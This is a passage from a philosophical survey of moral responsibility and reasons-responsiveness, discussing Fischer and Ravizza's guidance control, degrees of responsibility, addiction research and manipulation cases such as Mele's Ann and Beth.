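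*Moral Responsibility for Actions* (Fischer and Ravizza 1998), the chapter of the book that deals with this problem, therefore separates receptivity from reactivity. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise the reasons there are, and reactivity is the capacity to choose and act in accordance with the reasons one recognises. A mechanism is moderately responsive, and responsive enough for guidance control, if it meets two conditions while we hold its kind fixed:

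- *Regular receptivity.* The agent would recognise reasons, some of them moral, in a pattern that an outsider who knew her values and beliefs could understand.
- *Weak reactivity.* In at least one possible scenario, the agent would react to a sufficient reason to do otherwise by doing otherwise.

Fischer and Ravizza imagine a sane and reasonable outsider interviewing the agent about what he would count as a reason, to check that the pattern in his judgements is in touch with reality as well as consistent. Consistency is not enough because a deluded man's judgements might be perfectly consistent with one another.

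| Standard | Scenarios that count | Is the book thief responsible? | Is the saber killer responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Those most like the actual one in which there is sufficient reason to do otherwise | No, which seems wrong | No |
| Weak | Any one scenario | Yes | Yes, which seems wrong |
| Moderate | A wide range for receptivity, any one for reactivity | Yes | No |

The pattern must include moral reasons because an agent could be sensible about prices and penalties but have no idea that other people's suffering matters. According to Fischer and Ravizza, such an agent would not be an apt target for resentment. But the condition requires only that the agent recognise *some* moral reasons, and Patrick Todd and Neal Tognazzini object that these may be the wrong ones. A farmer might see that lying and theft are wrong but be unable to see, however patiently his neighbours explain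 it, that beating his horse is wrong. He recognises moral reasons in a fairly regular pattern, so he counts as responsible for the beating, although he could not have recognised the reason against it.

Huckleberry Finn is also an awkward case for Fischer and Ravizza. Reactivity means acting on reasons one recognises, and Huck did not recognise his friendship with Jim as a sufficient reason to lie to the slave-hunters, so protecting Jim looks like a failure to react to the reasons Huck thought he had. Fischer and Ravizza could say that a person can recognise a reason without judging it to be a reason, and that Huck perhaps does so just by noticing how frightened Jim is. They would then need to explain how much noticing is enough.

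### The man who would leave only for a fire

Regular receptivity requires the agent to recognise a pattern of reasons, while weak reactivity requires only that the mechanism react to a reason to do otherwise in a single case. Fischer and Ravizza justify this difference by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece". They argue that if a mechanism reacts to one reason to do otherwise, it can react to any such reason that the agent recognises. Receptivity is different, because someone who recognises one reason may be blind to others, as the farmer is. The book thief would have put the book back to save his own life, so he is able to act on a reason, and he could have used that ability when the reason was merely that stealing is wrong.

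Mele tested this claim with an agoraphobic called Fred, who has not left his house in ten years despite everything his family has said and offered. Fred stays home on the day of his daughter's wedding, although he understands that he ought to go. But he fears fire even more than going outside, and if his house had been on fire that day, he would have gone out and attended the wedding. He is therefore regularly receptive and weakly reactive, so the theory implies that he is responsible for missing the wedding. Mele thought that a fear that only a fire can overcome is too crippling for Fred to be responsible for missing it, provided that he was not responsible for developing the fear.

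Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Fred is responsible but deny that this implies he is to blame. They want to distinguish Fred, whose urge to stay inside is very strong, from someone whose urge is literally irresistible or whose brain a manipulator controls. They also suggest that a theory of blame could consider how drastic an incentive Fred needs to go outside.

Comparing Fred with the second bank teller shows why this is unsatisfying. The teller is responsible but not to blame because giving up the money was reasonable with a gun pointing at him. Fred has no such justification, and he would agree that he doesn't. If Fred is not to blame, it must be because going out was so hard for him, and that looks like a lack of control. In that case, Fischer and Ravizza have left part of the assessment of control to the theory of blame.

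The claim that reactivity is all of a piece is also doubtful. A jammed door that gives way when a lorry hits it may still have been impossible to open by hand. Fischer and Ravizza can object that reasons are not forces, and that Fred would leave the burning house because he understood the danger, not because something pushed him. But what he understands about the wedding does not get him to leave the house, and the difference seems to lie in how frightened he is. In a footnote to the 2006 paper, Fischer allows that this general capacity to react may be very hard to exercise in some situations. This makes the claim easier to defend but also weaker, because we can know that Fred "can" go to the wedding, in a sense compatible with enormous difficulty, without knowing whether anyone could reasonably expect him to.

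A variant of the saber killer case also challenges moderate responsiveness. Suppose that a man on the ferry recognises every reason a sane person would, and is horrified by what he is doing, but would react only to the sight of that pipe. He meets both conditions. If the bizarre exception was not enough to make the original killer responsible, it is hard to see why it should be enough here.

McKenna recommends a somewhat stricter condition, under which the agent must react in more than one scenario, though in a narrower pattern than receptivity requires. He does not say exactly how strict it should be, but in a note he suggests making it strong enough to deal with the counterexamples, which could still leave it weaker than the condition on receptivity. His own example of Edwina shows that the scenarios must also make sense together. By 2006 Fischer was willing to let Mele strengthen the condition,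 and he spoke of "spheres of responsiveness", the outermost of which might not be enough for responsibility. Fred would react only in an outer sphere. Fischer did not try to draw the borders, and said he was not sure what to think about such cases. If responsiveness comes in spheres, it is a matter of degree, and the theory needs a threshold.

### Which mechanism?

The test holds the mechanism fixed, so applying it requires knowing what counts as the same mechanism. Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean little more than the way an action comes about, and he says that people have intuitions about the clear cases. Frankfurt's example is a clear case, since nobody would confuse ordinary deliberation with electronic stimulation of the brain.

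Some descriptions of a mechanism are too narrow. If we describe a man's mechanism as "the deliberation that ends in his going to the game", he cannot act from it and stay at home, so no mechanism described this way could be responsive to reasons. Fischer excludes descriptions that already contain the action. We can still describe a mechanism in many ways, as three descriptions of what keeps Fred indoors show.

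| Mechanism held fixed | Reasons that would get Fred out of the house | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary practical reasoning | Most good reasons | Responsible |
| Reasoning in the grip of agoraphobia | A fire, and perhaps a few other terrors | Responsible under weak reactivity, but not under a stricter condition |
| Reasoning in the grip of agoraphobia, with no greater fear present | None | Not responsible |

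The top row seems wrong because it ignores Fred's condition. Coates and Swenson would presumably prefer the middle row, since they describe the mechanism of a woman with depression as her "depressed practical reasoning". The bottom row is defensible too, because panic about a fire might well work differently from weighing up an invitation. A different mechanism would then have carried Fred out of the burning house, and Mele's objection would fail because Fred would not be responsible in the first place. However, people are likely to choose among these descriptions by asking whether Fred seems responsible, which the test was supposed to determine. Shepherd's account had a similar problem, because whether Artemis counted as shooting the deer intentionally depended on how far one allowed the deer to wander.

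In a note to his 2005 paper, McKenna mentions that the standards for when mechanisms count as the same could depend on how morally competent people interpret one another's actions as showing good or ill will. This might well match how people sort cases. But someone who can already tell whether an action shows good or ill will knows much of what a theory of responsibility should explain.

### Agents, opportunities and causes

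Given the trouble mechanisms cause, one could instead base responsibility on the responsiveness of agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three attempts to do this while dealing with the problem that led Fischer and Ravizza to mechanisms: McKenna (2013), David Brink and Dana Nelkin (2013), and Carolina Sartorio (2016).

McKenna argues that the agent herself can be responsive to reasons even in a Frankfurt case. The glass comparison helps show how this could be true. Foam does not make a glass less fragile, and Black's presence does not change how Jones understands and weighs reasons. To find out how responsive Jones is, we can ask what he would do without Black, just as we ask what would happen to the glass without the foam. This avoids the question of which process produced the killing, but it requires us to decide which facts belong to the agent and which to the situation.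 Black and his device clearly belong to the situation. Fred's phobia is harder to place, because it is part of him, though he might describe it as something that happened to him.

Brink and Nelkin hold that responsibility depends on both the agent's competence and her situation. A competent agent has the capacity to recognise reasons and the capacity to conform her will to them, and conforming in a single possible case is not enough to show the second. Her situation must also give her a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. Brink and Nelkin model this division on criminal law, which treats insanity and duress as different defences. Fred's capacity to conform his will to the reasons he recognises is damaged. The woman who gives her purse to a robber has both capacities intact, but the robber has taken away her fair opportunity to act otherwise.

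This is a clear improvement for such cases, because it separates two kinds of excuse that Shepherd had to cover with the single word "compulsion". But it also means that we can't first establish how much control someone has and then infer what she deserves. To decide whether an opportunity was fair, we have to judge how much hardship morality can demand that people endure, and we can't settle that by describing the agent's psychology.

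In *Causation and Free Will*, Sartorio keeps Frankfurt's original idea that only the actual causes of an action matter. Tests of responsiveness seem to conflict with this idea because they concern what would have happened in other circumstances. She reconciles the two by including absences among the actual causes. Suppose a woman takes a walk because she wants some air, but would have stayed in if her child had been sick or there had been a storm. The absence of these reasons to stay in is then also a cause of her walk. A compulsive thief would have stolen even if he had such reasons not to, so their absence is not a cause of his theft. The two actions therefore differ in their actual causes, even if both agents were equally unable to do otherwise.

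Sartorio must then say that the absence of reasons to refrain was also a cause of what Jones did, although Black would have made him do it even if there had been such reasons. She can appeal to other cases of backup causes. If one assassin shoots a man while another waits in case the first misses, the first shot causes the death even though the man would have died without it. Similarly, Black's readiness to step in need not stop the absence of reasons to refrain from being a cause of Jones's decision.

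Many philosophers doubt that an absence can cause anything, and those who think it can need to explain why the lack of a storm caused the walk but the lack of a passing elephant did not. Sartorio's view also leaves the difficulty about Fred unresolved. The absence of a fire was presumably among the causes of his staying indoors, so to distinguish him from someone who freely stays at home, she has to say how many absent reasons, and what kinds, must be among the causes. This is the question of reactivity again.

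### Responsiveness without endorsement, and the reverse

Fred badly wants to be rid of the fear that keeps him indoors. By Frankfurt's standard, he does not endorse that fear as a motive, but according to *Responsibility and Control*, he is still responsible for staying at home.

A fanatic can identify with his motive without being responsive to reasons. Suppose a man plants bombs in crowded stations out of hatred. He wants this hatred to move him, has no doubts about it, and in a calm moment would defend it as the basis of a good life. Frankfurt would call him wholehearted, and by Watson's 1975 standard he acts freely. But no argument would change his mind, and neither would the sight of the victims or the news that the bombs were ruining his own cause.

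The bomber reacts to some reasons, since he would put off an attack if the police were at the station. He therefore meets the requirement of weak reactivity, and whether he has guidance control depends on his receptivity. If he could see that the victims' suffering is a reason to stop but refuses to care, he may still meet the requirement of recognising moral reasons. If he can no longer see any moral reason, he lacks guidance control, and Fischer and Ravizza would have to say that he is not responsible for the bombings. Many people will find it perverse that fanaticism becomes an excuse when it is complete. Wolf's theory leads to a similar result, since he can't form his values in the light of what is true and good.

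In a later reply to Wolf, Watson offered a way to accept part of both verdicts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Watson distinguished attributing an action to someone from holding him accountable for it. To attribute an action to someone is to treat it as a sign of what he values. Holding him accountable involves making demands on him and treating him adversely if he fails to meet them, and only this raises questions of fairness. The bombings are fully attributable to the fanatic, and they justify a very low opinion of him. Whether it is fair to hold him accountable depends on whether he was ever in a position to see what was wrong with them.

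## How does responsiveness to reasons come in degrees?

Fred, who would leave his house only for a fire, passes Fischer and Ravizza's test for guidance control, and so does a man who steals a book because he feels like it. Yet most people would hold Fred less responsible for missing his daughter's wedding than the thief for the theft. Coates and Swenson think theories of responsibility explain what an agent needs to be responsible at all but largely neglect differences among agents who meet that requirement, even though people treat one another as more or less responsible all the time.

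Lawyers have also long had to decide how to treat partial insanity. Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, accepted that insanity could be partial but denied that partial insanity excused any offence. His Scottish contemporary George Mackenzie thought that if the law let off people who were completely mad, it should reduce the punishment of people who were partly so. In 1867, a Scottish judge invited a jury to convict a man named Dingwall of culpable homicide instead of murder because, although he was not insane, his state of mind was an extenuating circumstance. Many common-law countries now have a defence of diminished responsibility.

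Fischer and Ravizza can accept such judgements, because they hold that blame comes in degrees even though responsibility does not. Coates and Swenson think that both come in degrees, and that how responsible someone is depends on how much control she had.

### The distance to the nearest exception

Marcia promises to collect a friend from the airport and doesn't turn up. She has serious but not debilitating depression, and that day she had trouble getting off the couch. Thomas breaks the same promise on another occasion to watch one of his favourite films on television. Both knew that they ought to go. Both would have left home if the building had been on fire, or if a credible caller had offered them a million dollars to go out for an hour. So both are receptive and reactive enough to pass Fischer and Ravizza's test, but Marcia seems less to blame than Thomas.

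Coates and Swenson explain the difference by asking how much would have to change before each of them acted well. We hold the mechanism fixed, as before, and consider the possible situations in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts on it. The closer the nearest of these is to the actual situation, the more reactive the agent is and the more responsible she is for what she did. Thomas would have gone to the airport if he had felt slightly less lazy or if something else had been on television. Marcia would have needed something like the fire or the million dollars.

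It is natural to say that keeping the promise was harder for Marcia. Coates and Swenson agree, but by "harder" they mean only that the nearest situation in which she keeps it is further away. They don't explain this by greater causal pressure on Marcia, because the pressure on the two of them might have been the same.

How close a possible situation is to the actual one depends on more than the number of facts they share. Coates and Swenson borrow an example about a climber, Dan, who reaches the top of El Capitan without slipping. A situation in which he slips but a brief suspension of gravity carries him to the top might share more facts with what actually happened than one in which he slips and dies. The fatal fall is still the closer possibility, because we normally hold the laws of nature fixed. Coates and Swenson admit that they have no full account of similarity and that people have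 to judge it as a whole. That judgement is easy in Marcia's case, but it would be much harder to say whether a change in someone's mood is larger or smaller than a change in the weather.

In Frankfurt's example, Black's presence makes the situation in which Jones spares Smith much more remote, because Black would have to be absent too, but it doesn't seem to make Jones any less to blame. Coates and Swenson therefore restrict the comparison to the causal sequences that lead to the action, and ignore anything that played no part in them.

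### Seeing fewer reasons

Distance does not explain every difference in responsibility. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, have each robbed a convenience store. Both could easily have noticed the security cameras and would have held back if they had, so they are equally reactive. But Coates and Swenson think Alexandra is less responsible because she is less receptive to reasons.

One agent can be less receptive to reasons than another in two ways. She may recognise a narrower range of reasons, as someone who never learned table manners misses many reasons of etiquette. Or her pattern of recognition may make less sense. A man with little money might think a 1,000-dollar ticket is too expensive but see no problem with a 600-dollar one. His judgements are harder to understand than those of someone equally poor who would refuse both, though they are not irrational in the way that Eric's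 were when he objected to paying 1,000 dollars but not 1,001. According to Coates and Swenson, young teenagers tend to do worse in both ways when the reasons are moral, because applying moral principles well takes experience.

In real cases, the two shortfalls usually occur together. Teenagers often have trouble controlling their impulses, which is a failure of reactivity, and depression can stop someone from seeing a sunny day as a reason for a walk, which is a failure to recognise reasons. So an account of Marcia or Alexandra must cover at least three things: how distant the nearest possible case is in which she reacts, how wide a range of reasons she recognises, and how much sense the pattern of those reasons makes. Coates and Swenson give no rule for combining them.

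### Two problems with distance

Kaiserman (2020), in *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, starts from the idea that an action is free to the extent that the agent was sensitive, in acting, to the reasons for and against it. He has also pointed out a problem for measures based on distance. Suppose Alan gives in to temptation and breaks his diet by eating a slice of cake. Becky had poisoned the cake, regretted it, and very nearly told him. If she had told him, he would have refused it. Her near-confession brings the situation in which Alan refuses the cake much closer, but it can't make him any more responsible for breaking his diet.

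Coates and Swenson might reply that we should ignore Becky's hesitation because it played no part in Alan's eating the cake. This seems right, but the same problem arises without Becky. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the correct medicine. Only a very unlikely discovery would have given her a reason not to, and she would have acted on it at once. Because the discovery is so remote, the nearest situation in which she withholds the medicine is remote too, and she looks as unresponsive as Marcia. Measuring responsiveness by this distance conflates how remote a reason is with how readily the agent would act on it.

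Kaiserman's suggestion is to use a ratio. Applied to reasons, it would look like this:

responsiveness = (distance to the nearest situation with sufficient reason to do otherwise) ÷ (distance to the nearest such situation in which the agent does otherwise)

The nurse scores 1, because the two distances are the same. But Thomas and Marcia actually had sufficient reason to go to the airport, so the first distance is zero for them, and they both score 0. Such a ratio cannot compare people who did wrong knowingly, and those are the people we most want to compare. Subtracting the first distance from the second works better. A larger difference means less responsiveness, and the difference is zero for the nurse, small for Thomas and large for Marcia. Subtraction also gives the right answer about Alan, because Becky's near-confession shortens both distances by the same amount.

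Both formulas, however, require numerical distances. With comparative similarity, we know only that one situation is closer than another, but to subtract distances we would have to know how much closer. Nobody has a scale for measuring this across possible situations in general, although in some experiments a price can serve as one.

### How much did reasons contribute?

Kaiserman prefers to measure responsiveness by an action's actual causes. He builds on Sartorio's view that these causes include the absence of reasons to act differently. He holds that people are responsible for an action to the extent that reasons for it, and the absence of reasons against it, contributed to causing it.

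He means that one cause can contribute more to an action than another, not that an action can be partly caused. He compares causing something to writing a book. One of several authors can contribute 40 per cent of the work, but nobody can be 40 per cent an author. Similarly, a craving and a reason might together cause someone to take a drug, with the craving contributing more.

The account also applies to people who act well. A young child resists one marshmallow because she has been promised two later. But she would have given in at a different time of day, or if anything had distracted her. Kaiserman thinks she deserves only partial credit, because her restraint also depended on circumstances that gave her no reason to wait. Coates and Swenson's measure does not easily account for her case, since she did what she had most reason to do.

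Kaiserman's measure also avoids questions about backup mechanisms. Suppose a man's compulsive disorder was dormant when he ate a slice of cake, but would have taken over if he had tried to refuse. He ate for his own reasons, so he is as responsible as anyone else, even though he could not have done otherwise.

It is hard to say what the shares are. With a book, we can count chapters. But if taking away either a craving or a reason would have prevented an action, it isn't obvious what makes one of them the larger contributor. Kaiserman has tried to define contributions in terms of probability. He also acknowledges that the child's score depends on whether we count something like the time of day as a cause of her patience or only as a background condition. This measure requires judgements of causal importance, which are no easier to make than the judgements of similarity that the measure by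 distance requires.

### Difficulty, effort and sacrifice

Nelkin (2016) argues in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness* that how much praise or blame someone deserves depends partly on how difficult the action was and how much sacrifice it required. She thinks that even a finely graded measure of responsiveness to reasons fails to capture difficulty.

*Degrees of Epistemic Criticizability*, a paper about faulty beliefs, recounts one of her arguments, which concerns a third person who fails to go to the airport. He isn't depressed and recognises the reasons to go, but he doesn't care about other people, so he too would have gone only because of a fire or for a fortune. His distance is the same as Marcia's, but going would have required no great effort or sacrifice from him. If difficulty just is distance, as Coates and Swenson say, then going was as hard for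 him as for her, which is very implausible.

*Degrees of Epistemic Criticizability* proposes fixing this by first asking what the agent would do if he cared about responding well to moral reasons, and only then measuring the distance. If the indifferent man had cared, he would have driven to the airport, so his indifference no longer counts in his favour. Marcia, however, might have stayed on the couch no matter how much she cared.

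The repair works for Marcia if depression leaves her caring but takes away her ability to act. But depression often makes people care less. If that is how it kept her at home, then when we ask what she would have done if she had cared, we imagine away the illness along with its effects, and she turns out to be as much to blame as the indifferent man. The paper separates the cases by distinguishing indifference that is part of a person's character from indifference that results from a pathology or outside influence. This may be the right distinction, but to draw it we have to know which motives are the agent's own, and a measure of responsiveness was supposed to work without that knowledge.

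The same paper reports a related example from Hannah Tierney. A husband finds it very difficult to keep his promise to do the shopping because he considers shopping beneath him. He may really have to struggle with himself to do it, but this difficulty doesn't excuse him. Tierney concludes that blame also depends on the quality of the reasons for which people act.

### More control does not always mean more blame

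Nelkin's account covers praise as well as blame, which shows why we need to distinguish degrees of control from degrees of either. If Marcia had forced herself off the couch and driven to the airport, she would have deserved more thanks from her friend than Thomas would have for switching off his film. If her depression simply reduced her responsibility, it would reduce her credit for going as well as her blame for staying. Instead, it seems to increase the credit and reduce the blame. This couldn't happen if we calculated both just by multiplying the value of the action by a single number for her degree of control.

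Two people can also have the same control but deserve different amounts of blame, because they do different wrongs. If Thomas had promised to take his friend to hospital for dialysis, his failure would have been much worse, though he would have been no less able to keep the promise. Someone with full control, like the second bank teller, may deserve no blame at all.

To decide how much to blame someone, we therefore need to know not only how much control she had but also what she did, why she did it, and what she would have had to sacrifice to act better. Measures of control are more plausible when we don't expect them to supply all of this. But Nelkin's objection still counts against distance as a measure of control, as well as of blame, because the indifferent man could have driven to the airport with little effort and Marcia could not.

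### Nearness or proportion?

Coates and Swenson look only at the nearest situation in which the agent reacts. One could instead count how many situations she would react in, much as Shepherd measures control of execution by a success rate. The invented example below shows that the two methods can give different results.

Gina and Hal have each resolved not to drink on weekdays, and each stops at a bar on a Tuesday. We consider ten other ways the evening might have gone, in all of which both would have had sufficient reason to go straight home. We number these scenarios from 1 (most like the actual evening) to 10 (least like it). Gina would have gone home only in scenario 1, and Hal only in scenarios 6 to 10.

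| Measure | Gina | Hal | Who ranks higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the nearest reaction | 1st | 6th | Gina |
| Proportion of scenarios with a reaction | 0.10 | 0.50 | Hal |
| Proportion, with weights falling evenly from 10 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.27 | Hal |
| Proportion, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10 | 0.34 | 0.22 | Gina |

The last two rows show attempts to combine the methods by giving closer scenarios more weight. But Gina ranks higher with one set of weights and Hal with the other, and we can't tell which set to use from anything about either of them.

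We might have a practical reason to prefer one measure. If Gina's sister wants to know how easily that Tuesday could have gone better, she should ask about the nearest scenarios. Hal's employer, deciding whether to send him abroad for a year, needs to know how Hal behaves across a wide range of conditions. Both are reasonable questions about control, and they have different answers.

The strength of the ten reasons also matters, and neither measure takes it into account. A scenario can be close to the actual one even if the reason in it is very strong, as when a child who narrowly avoided an accident might easily have been hurt. Suppose that in scenario 1 it is raining and Gina would rather not get wet, while in scenarios 6 to 10 somebody badly needs help. Gina would then go home to avoid the rain but not to help an injured friend, and her high rank for nearness would look accidental. If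 the reasons were swapped, Hal would look worse.

Agule (2017), in *Responsibility, Reasons-responsiveness, and History*, distinguishes the scope of an agent's responsiveness, which is how many kinds of reasons she responds to, from its strength, which is how strongly she responds to any one of them. Someone who is good at recognising reasons but bad at acting on them may be about as responsive overall as someone with the opposite strengths. Agule compares these capacities to the ability to run a mile in six minutes. The marathon runner Paula Radcliffe could do it regularly and with little effort, while he could do it only occasionally and with tremendous effort. A capacity can be measured by how often someone succeeds, how much effort she needs and in how wide a range of circumstances she can succeed. These measures often rise and fall together, but they don't have to.

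We can still sometimes say who has more control. If one person reacts wherever another does, and in some other scenarios too, she must do at least as well on every measure in the table. Thomas and Marcia are probably like this, since any reason that would have got Marcia out of the house would presumably have moved Thomas too. That is why comparing them seemed so easy. But some pairs, like Gina and Hal, have no definite order until we specify which kind of control matters. A single scale leaves out part of each agent's profile, as with Shepherd's darts players.

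### Cocaine or five dollars

Frankfurt stipulated that his addicts' cravings were irresistible, but some descriptions of real addiction come close to this. In 2002, the philosopher Louis Charland argued that people addicted to heroin cannot validly consent to a study that offers them heroin, because they cannot refuse it. If he is right, their reactivity is zero whenever the drug is available.

Researchers can test this by offering people a choice. In *Alternative Reinforcers Differentially Modify Cocaine Self-Administration by Humans* (2000), Carl Hart and colleagues studied regular smokers of crack cocaine who were not looking for treatment and who lived in a research unit during the study. Participants sampled the day's dose, then chose several times between another dose and an alternative worth five dollars, which was cash on some days and a voucher for goods on others. They chose cocaine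 more often when the dose was larger, and less often when the alternative was cash. A 2013 *New York Times* profile of Hart reported that when he later raised the offer to 20 dollars, every user of crack or methamphetamine took the money, although they would not receive it until the study ended.

These people had the drug in front of them and had just taken some. If their behaviour had been entirely out of their control, neither the size of the dose nor the form of the payment should have mattered. But their choices changed in an understandable way: they took more cocaine when it was worth more to them and less when the alternative was worth more. Fred needed a fire to get him outside, whereas a few dollars were enough to change some of their choices, and a small payment is a much smaller departure from ordinary life than a fire.

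The experiment supports only a limited conclusion because it was small and its participants were volunteers in a quiet unit, away from their dealers, their friends and most of their troubles. They could take cocaine without paying for it and often expected another chance soon. A man who turns down a dose there may act from a different mechanism when he is alone at night, has been awake for two days and passes the house where he usually buys. Fischer and Ravizza's test requires us to hold the mechanism fixed, and we can't tell from a laboratory experiment alone whether the mechanism is the same in both situations.

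There is also a large difference between refusing one dose and staying off the drug. Suppose a woman has a 0.98 probability (an invented figure) of resisting each temptation, independently of the others. Her chance of resisting 100 in a row is 0.98^100, or about 0.13. Someone who watched a single choice would think she had excellent control, while someone who checked on her after 100 temptations would probably find that she had relapsed. Both could be right, because the first would be judging her control over a single choice and the second her control over staying off the drug.

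### Paying people to abstain

Contingency management tests control over a longer period and outside the laboratory. Clinics give patients vouchers, prizes or money when a test, usually of their urine, shows that they haven't taken the drug. In 2005, Nancy Petry and colleagues reported a trial with 415 people at community clinics who used cocaine, methamphetamine or similar stimulants. All of them received the usual treatment for 12 weeks. Half could also draw slips for a chance to win prizes whenever they gave a clean sample, and they got more draws the longer they abstained. They won prizes worth about 200 dollars on average. In this group, 19 per cent abstained for all 12 weeks, compared with 5 per cent of those who received only the usual treatment.

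More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. A 2021 meta-analysis by Hypatia Bolívar and colleagues combined 60 studies of patients taking medication for opioid addiction. Contingency management improved abstinence by 0.58 standard deviations on average, and abstinence from stimulants by 0.70. If results in both groups are normally distributed, the average effect means that about 72 per cent of the patients who received incentives did better than the average patient who did not.

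The effect gets smaller once the payments stop. Meredith Ginley and colleagues, also in 2021, combined 23 trials that tested patients after the incentives ended, typically about six months later. The odds of abstinence were 1.22 times as high for patients who had received contingency management as for those given other treatments. So some of the benefit seems to last, but the patients had mostly been responding to the incentives.

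These trials are good evidence against a total loss of control, because a prize can't help someone who is unable to act on any reason to abstain. But in Petry's trial, about four in five of the patients who could win prizes did not stay abstinent for the full 12 weeks. Some may have dropped out for reasons that had nothing to do with craving, and others may not have wanted to stop. The trial compares groups, so we can't tell from it whether the incentives helped everyone a little or a minority a great deal. These possibilities have very different implications for how responsible any particular patient is.

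The success of small prizes is also puzzling because many of these patients already had much better reasons to stop, including their health, jobs and children. If people react first to the strongest reasons, a prize worth a few dollars should have added almost nothing. One explanation is that the prize comes soon and is tied to each clean sample, whereas the damage to someone's health is distant and no single dose seems to cause it. If so, the patients' control depends on when a reason takes effect as well as on how strong it is. Measures based on nearness or proportion miss this unless we vary the timing in the scenarios we consider.

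### Reduced or absent?

The psychologist Gene Heyman uses evidence of this kind to argue in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009) that addiction is not compulsive. He thinks addicts choose badly for the ordinary reason that they consider one occasion at a time. Taking the drug may be the best option if one considers only tonight, but a long series of such nights is worse than a life without the drug. People who choose this way will keep taking the drug and regret the result.

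Heyman also points out that most addicts eventually stop, often without treatment and often because of pressures such as money or family. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) analysed a large American survey and found that half of the people who had been dependent on cocaine no longer were about five years after their dependence began. The same proportion was reached after about six years for cannabis, 14 for alcohol and 26 for nicotine. Such surveys probably miss many of the worst cases, because they leave out people who have died, and people in prison or without a home are harder to reach. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that addiction generally destroys people's ability to stop.

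Hanna Pickard, a philosopher who has also worked in a clinic, agrees that addicts keep some control, but gives more weight to what makes that control hard to use. In *The Purpose in Chronic Addiction* (2012), she argues that many people keep taking drugs because the drugs do something for them, such as relieving distress, and because they have little to look forward to if they stop. Her recent book, *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, takes its title from experiments on animals kept alone with nothing else to do, and rejects the view that addiction is always a brain disease. If she is right, a poor alternative can explain why someone uses drugs even if they have lost none of their capacity to choose. For example, a woman who has nowhere to live may respond perfectly well to her reasons and still not find enough reason to stop.

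Defenders of the brain-disease account have two replies, the first based on changes in the brain. In a 2016 review, Nora Volkow, George Koob and Thomas McLellan described how repeated drug use dulls the response to ordinary rewards, makes reminders of the drug more powerful, and weakens the regions involved in decision-making and self-control. We can't tell from these findings alone how much control is left, since all learning changes the brain. But they suggest why control might be reduced, and why a person might respond to cash in a quiet ward but not to something more important at home.

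Their second reply is that a disease need not remove choice. Markus Heilig and colleagues argued in 2021 that evidence of recovery and of responses to incentives is compatible with calling addiction a brain disease, partly because surveys mix mild cases with severe ones. This is a fair point about the word "disease" and about the danger of generalising from people who recovered easily. But those who make it give up the claim that the loss of control is total. If both sides accept that control is reduced, they disagree mainly about how much it is reduced and in whom, and experiments on average users won't settle that.

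Some accounts of compulsion also don't require desires to be irresistible. Richard Holton and Kent Berridge (2013) place addiction between compulsion and choice. They draw on evidence that people can want a drug without liking it, and may crave it intensely even when they expect no pleasure from it and see nothing good in taking it. People with such cravings still have some capacity to resist, but resisting takes effort. Kaiserman uses this evidence to distinguish among addicts. Someone who takes a drug to relieve withdrawal acts for a reason and may be fully responsible, but someone whose craving is no longer connected to what she likes or values is less responsible, because reasons contributed less to what she did. Both might accept the same payment to abstain, in which case they would get the same score in the choice experiments.

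Owen Flanagan, a philosopher who was himself addicted to alcohol and sedatives, defends the importance of first-hand experience in *What Is It Like to Be an Addict?* (2025). Many addicts say that they can't stop, and the fact that they sometimes refuse a dose is not a good reason to dismiss this. They may be accurately reporting years of repeated failure, or how much effort each refusal takes. An experiment that offers five dollars instead of a dose measures neither. It could come closer by raising the offer to find the smallest sum each person would accept, and by repeating this under stress, after a bad night and in the places where the person usually takes the drug.

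Even with a complete record of this kind, we would not know how much to blame her. Pickard recommends that clinicians treat patients as responsible for their drug use without blaming them for it. They ask patients to make choices and keep to agreements, which would be pointless if the patients had no control, but they also bear in mind how hard it is for someone to give up her only source of relief.

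## Does it matter how an agent came to have its motives?

Most of the conditions on control that philosophers have proposed depend only on an agent's state of mind when she acts, such as whether she endorses her motive, values what she does or would respond to a good reason. In principle, someone else could have produced that state last night without telling her, and she would meet the same conditions as if she had developed it over forty years. Even a complete record of how she now responds to cash, stress and craving would not show which had happened.

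On a structural account, an agent's control depends only on how she is organised when she acts, while on a historical account it also depends on how she came to be organised that way. Mele defends a historical account of moral responsibility. In *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents* (2025), he holds that the same person in the same state of mind might be responsible for an action if she had got into that state in one way but not in another.

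### Ann and Beth

Mele's best-known example, from 1995, concerns two philosophers. Ann devotes her life to her work, and she developed the values behind this devotion herself. Beth produces less, and their dean, who wants her to be more like Ann, has brainwashers secretly instill Ann's values in Beth. When Beth reflects on her new way of life, she embraces it wholeheartedly. Neither woman can now shed her values. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, quotes Mele's verdict that Beth has only "ersatz self-government", because the dean and his helpers seized control of the direction of her life.

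Structural accounts leave little room for this verdict. Beth has the second-order volitions that Frankfurt asks for, and she acts on what she values, as Watson required in 1975. Her devotion to philosophy expresses what she cares about, and it is well integrated into her personality if the brainwashers were thorough. Bratman could more easily accept the verdict, since he thinks policies get their authority from tying a person's life together over time, and Beth's new policies have not yet done so. But the same is true of the policy of a smoker who resolved last night, after honest reflection, to quit, and Bratman would hardly want to say that the smoker's resolution has no authority until it has lasted.

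Some readers may not mind calling Beth responsible for her long hours. De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* quotes a later pair of Mele's cases in which the manipulated agent is harder to hold responsible. Chuck enjoys killing people, and when he was younger he deliberately rid himself of his misgivings about cruelty. Sally is one of the gentlest people on earth until psychologists erase her values while she sleeps and replace them with Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour. The desire surprises her, but she finds that it fits her values perfectly, and she kills him that afternoon. Many people would blame Chuck for his killings but not Sally for hers.

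### Why Frankfurt and Talbert would blame her

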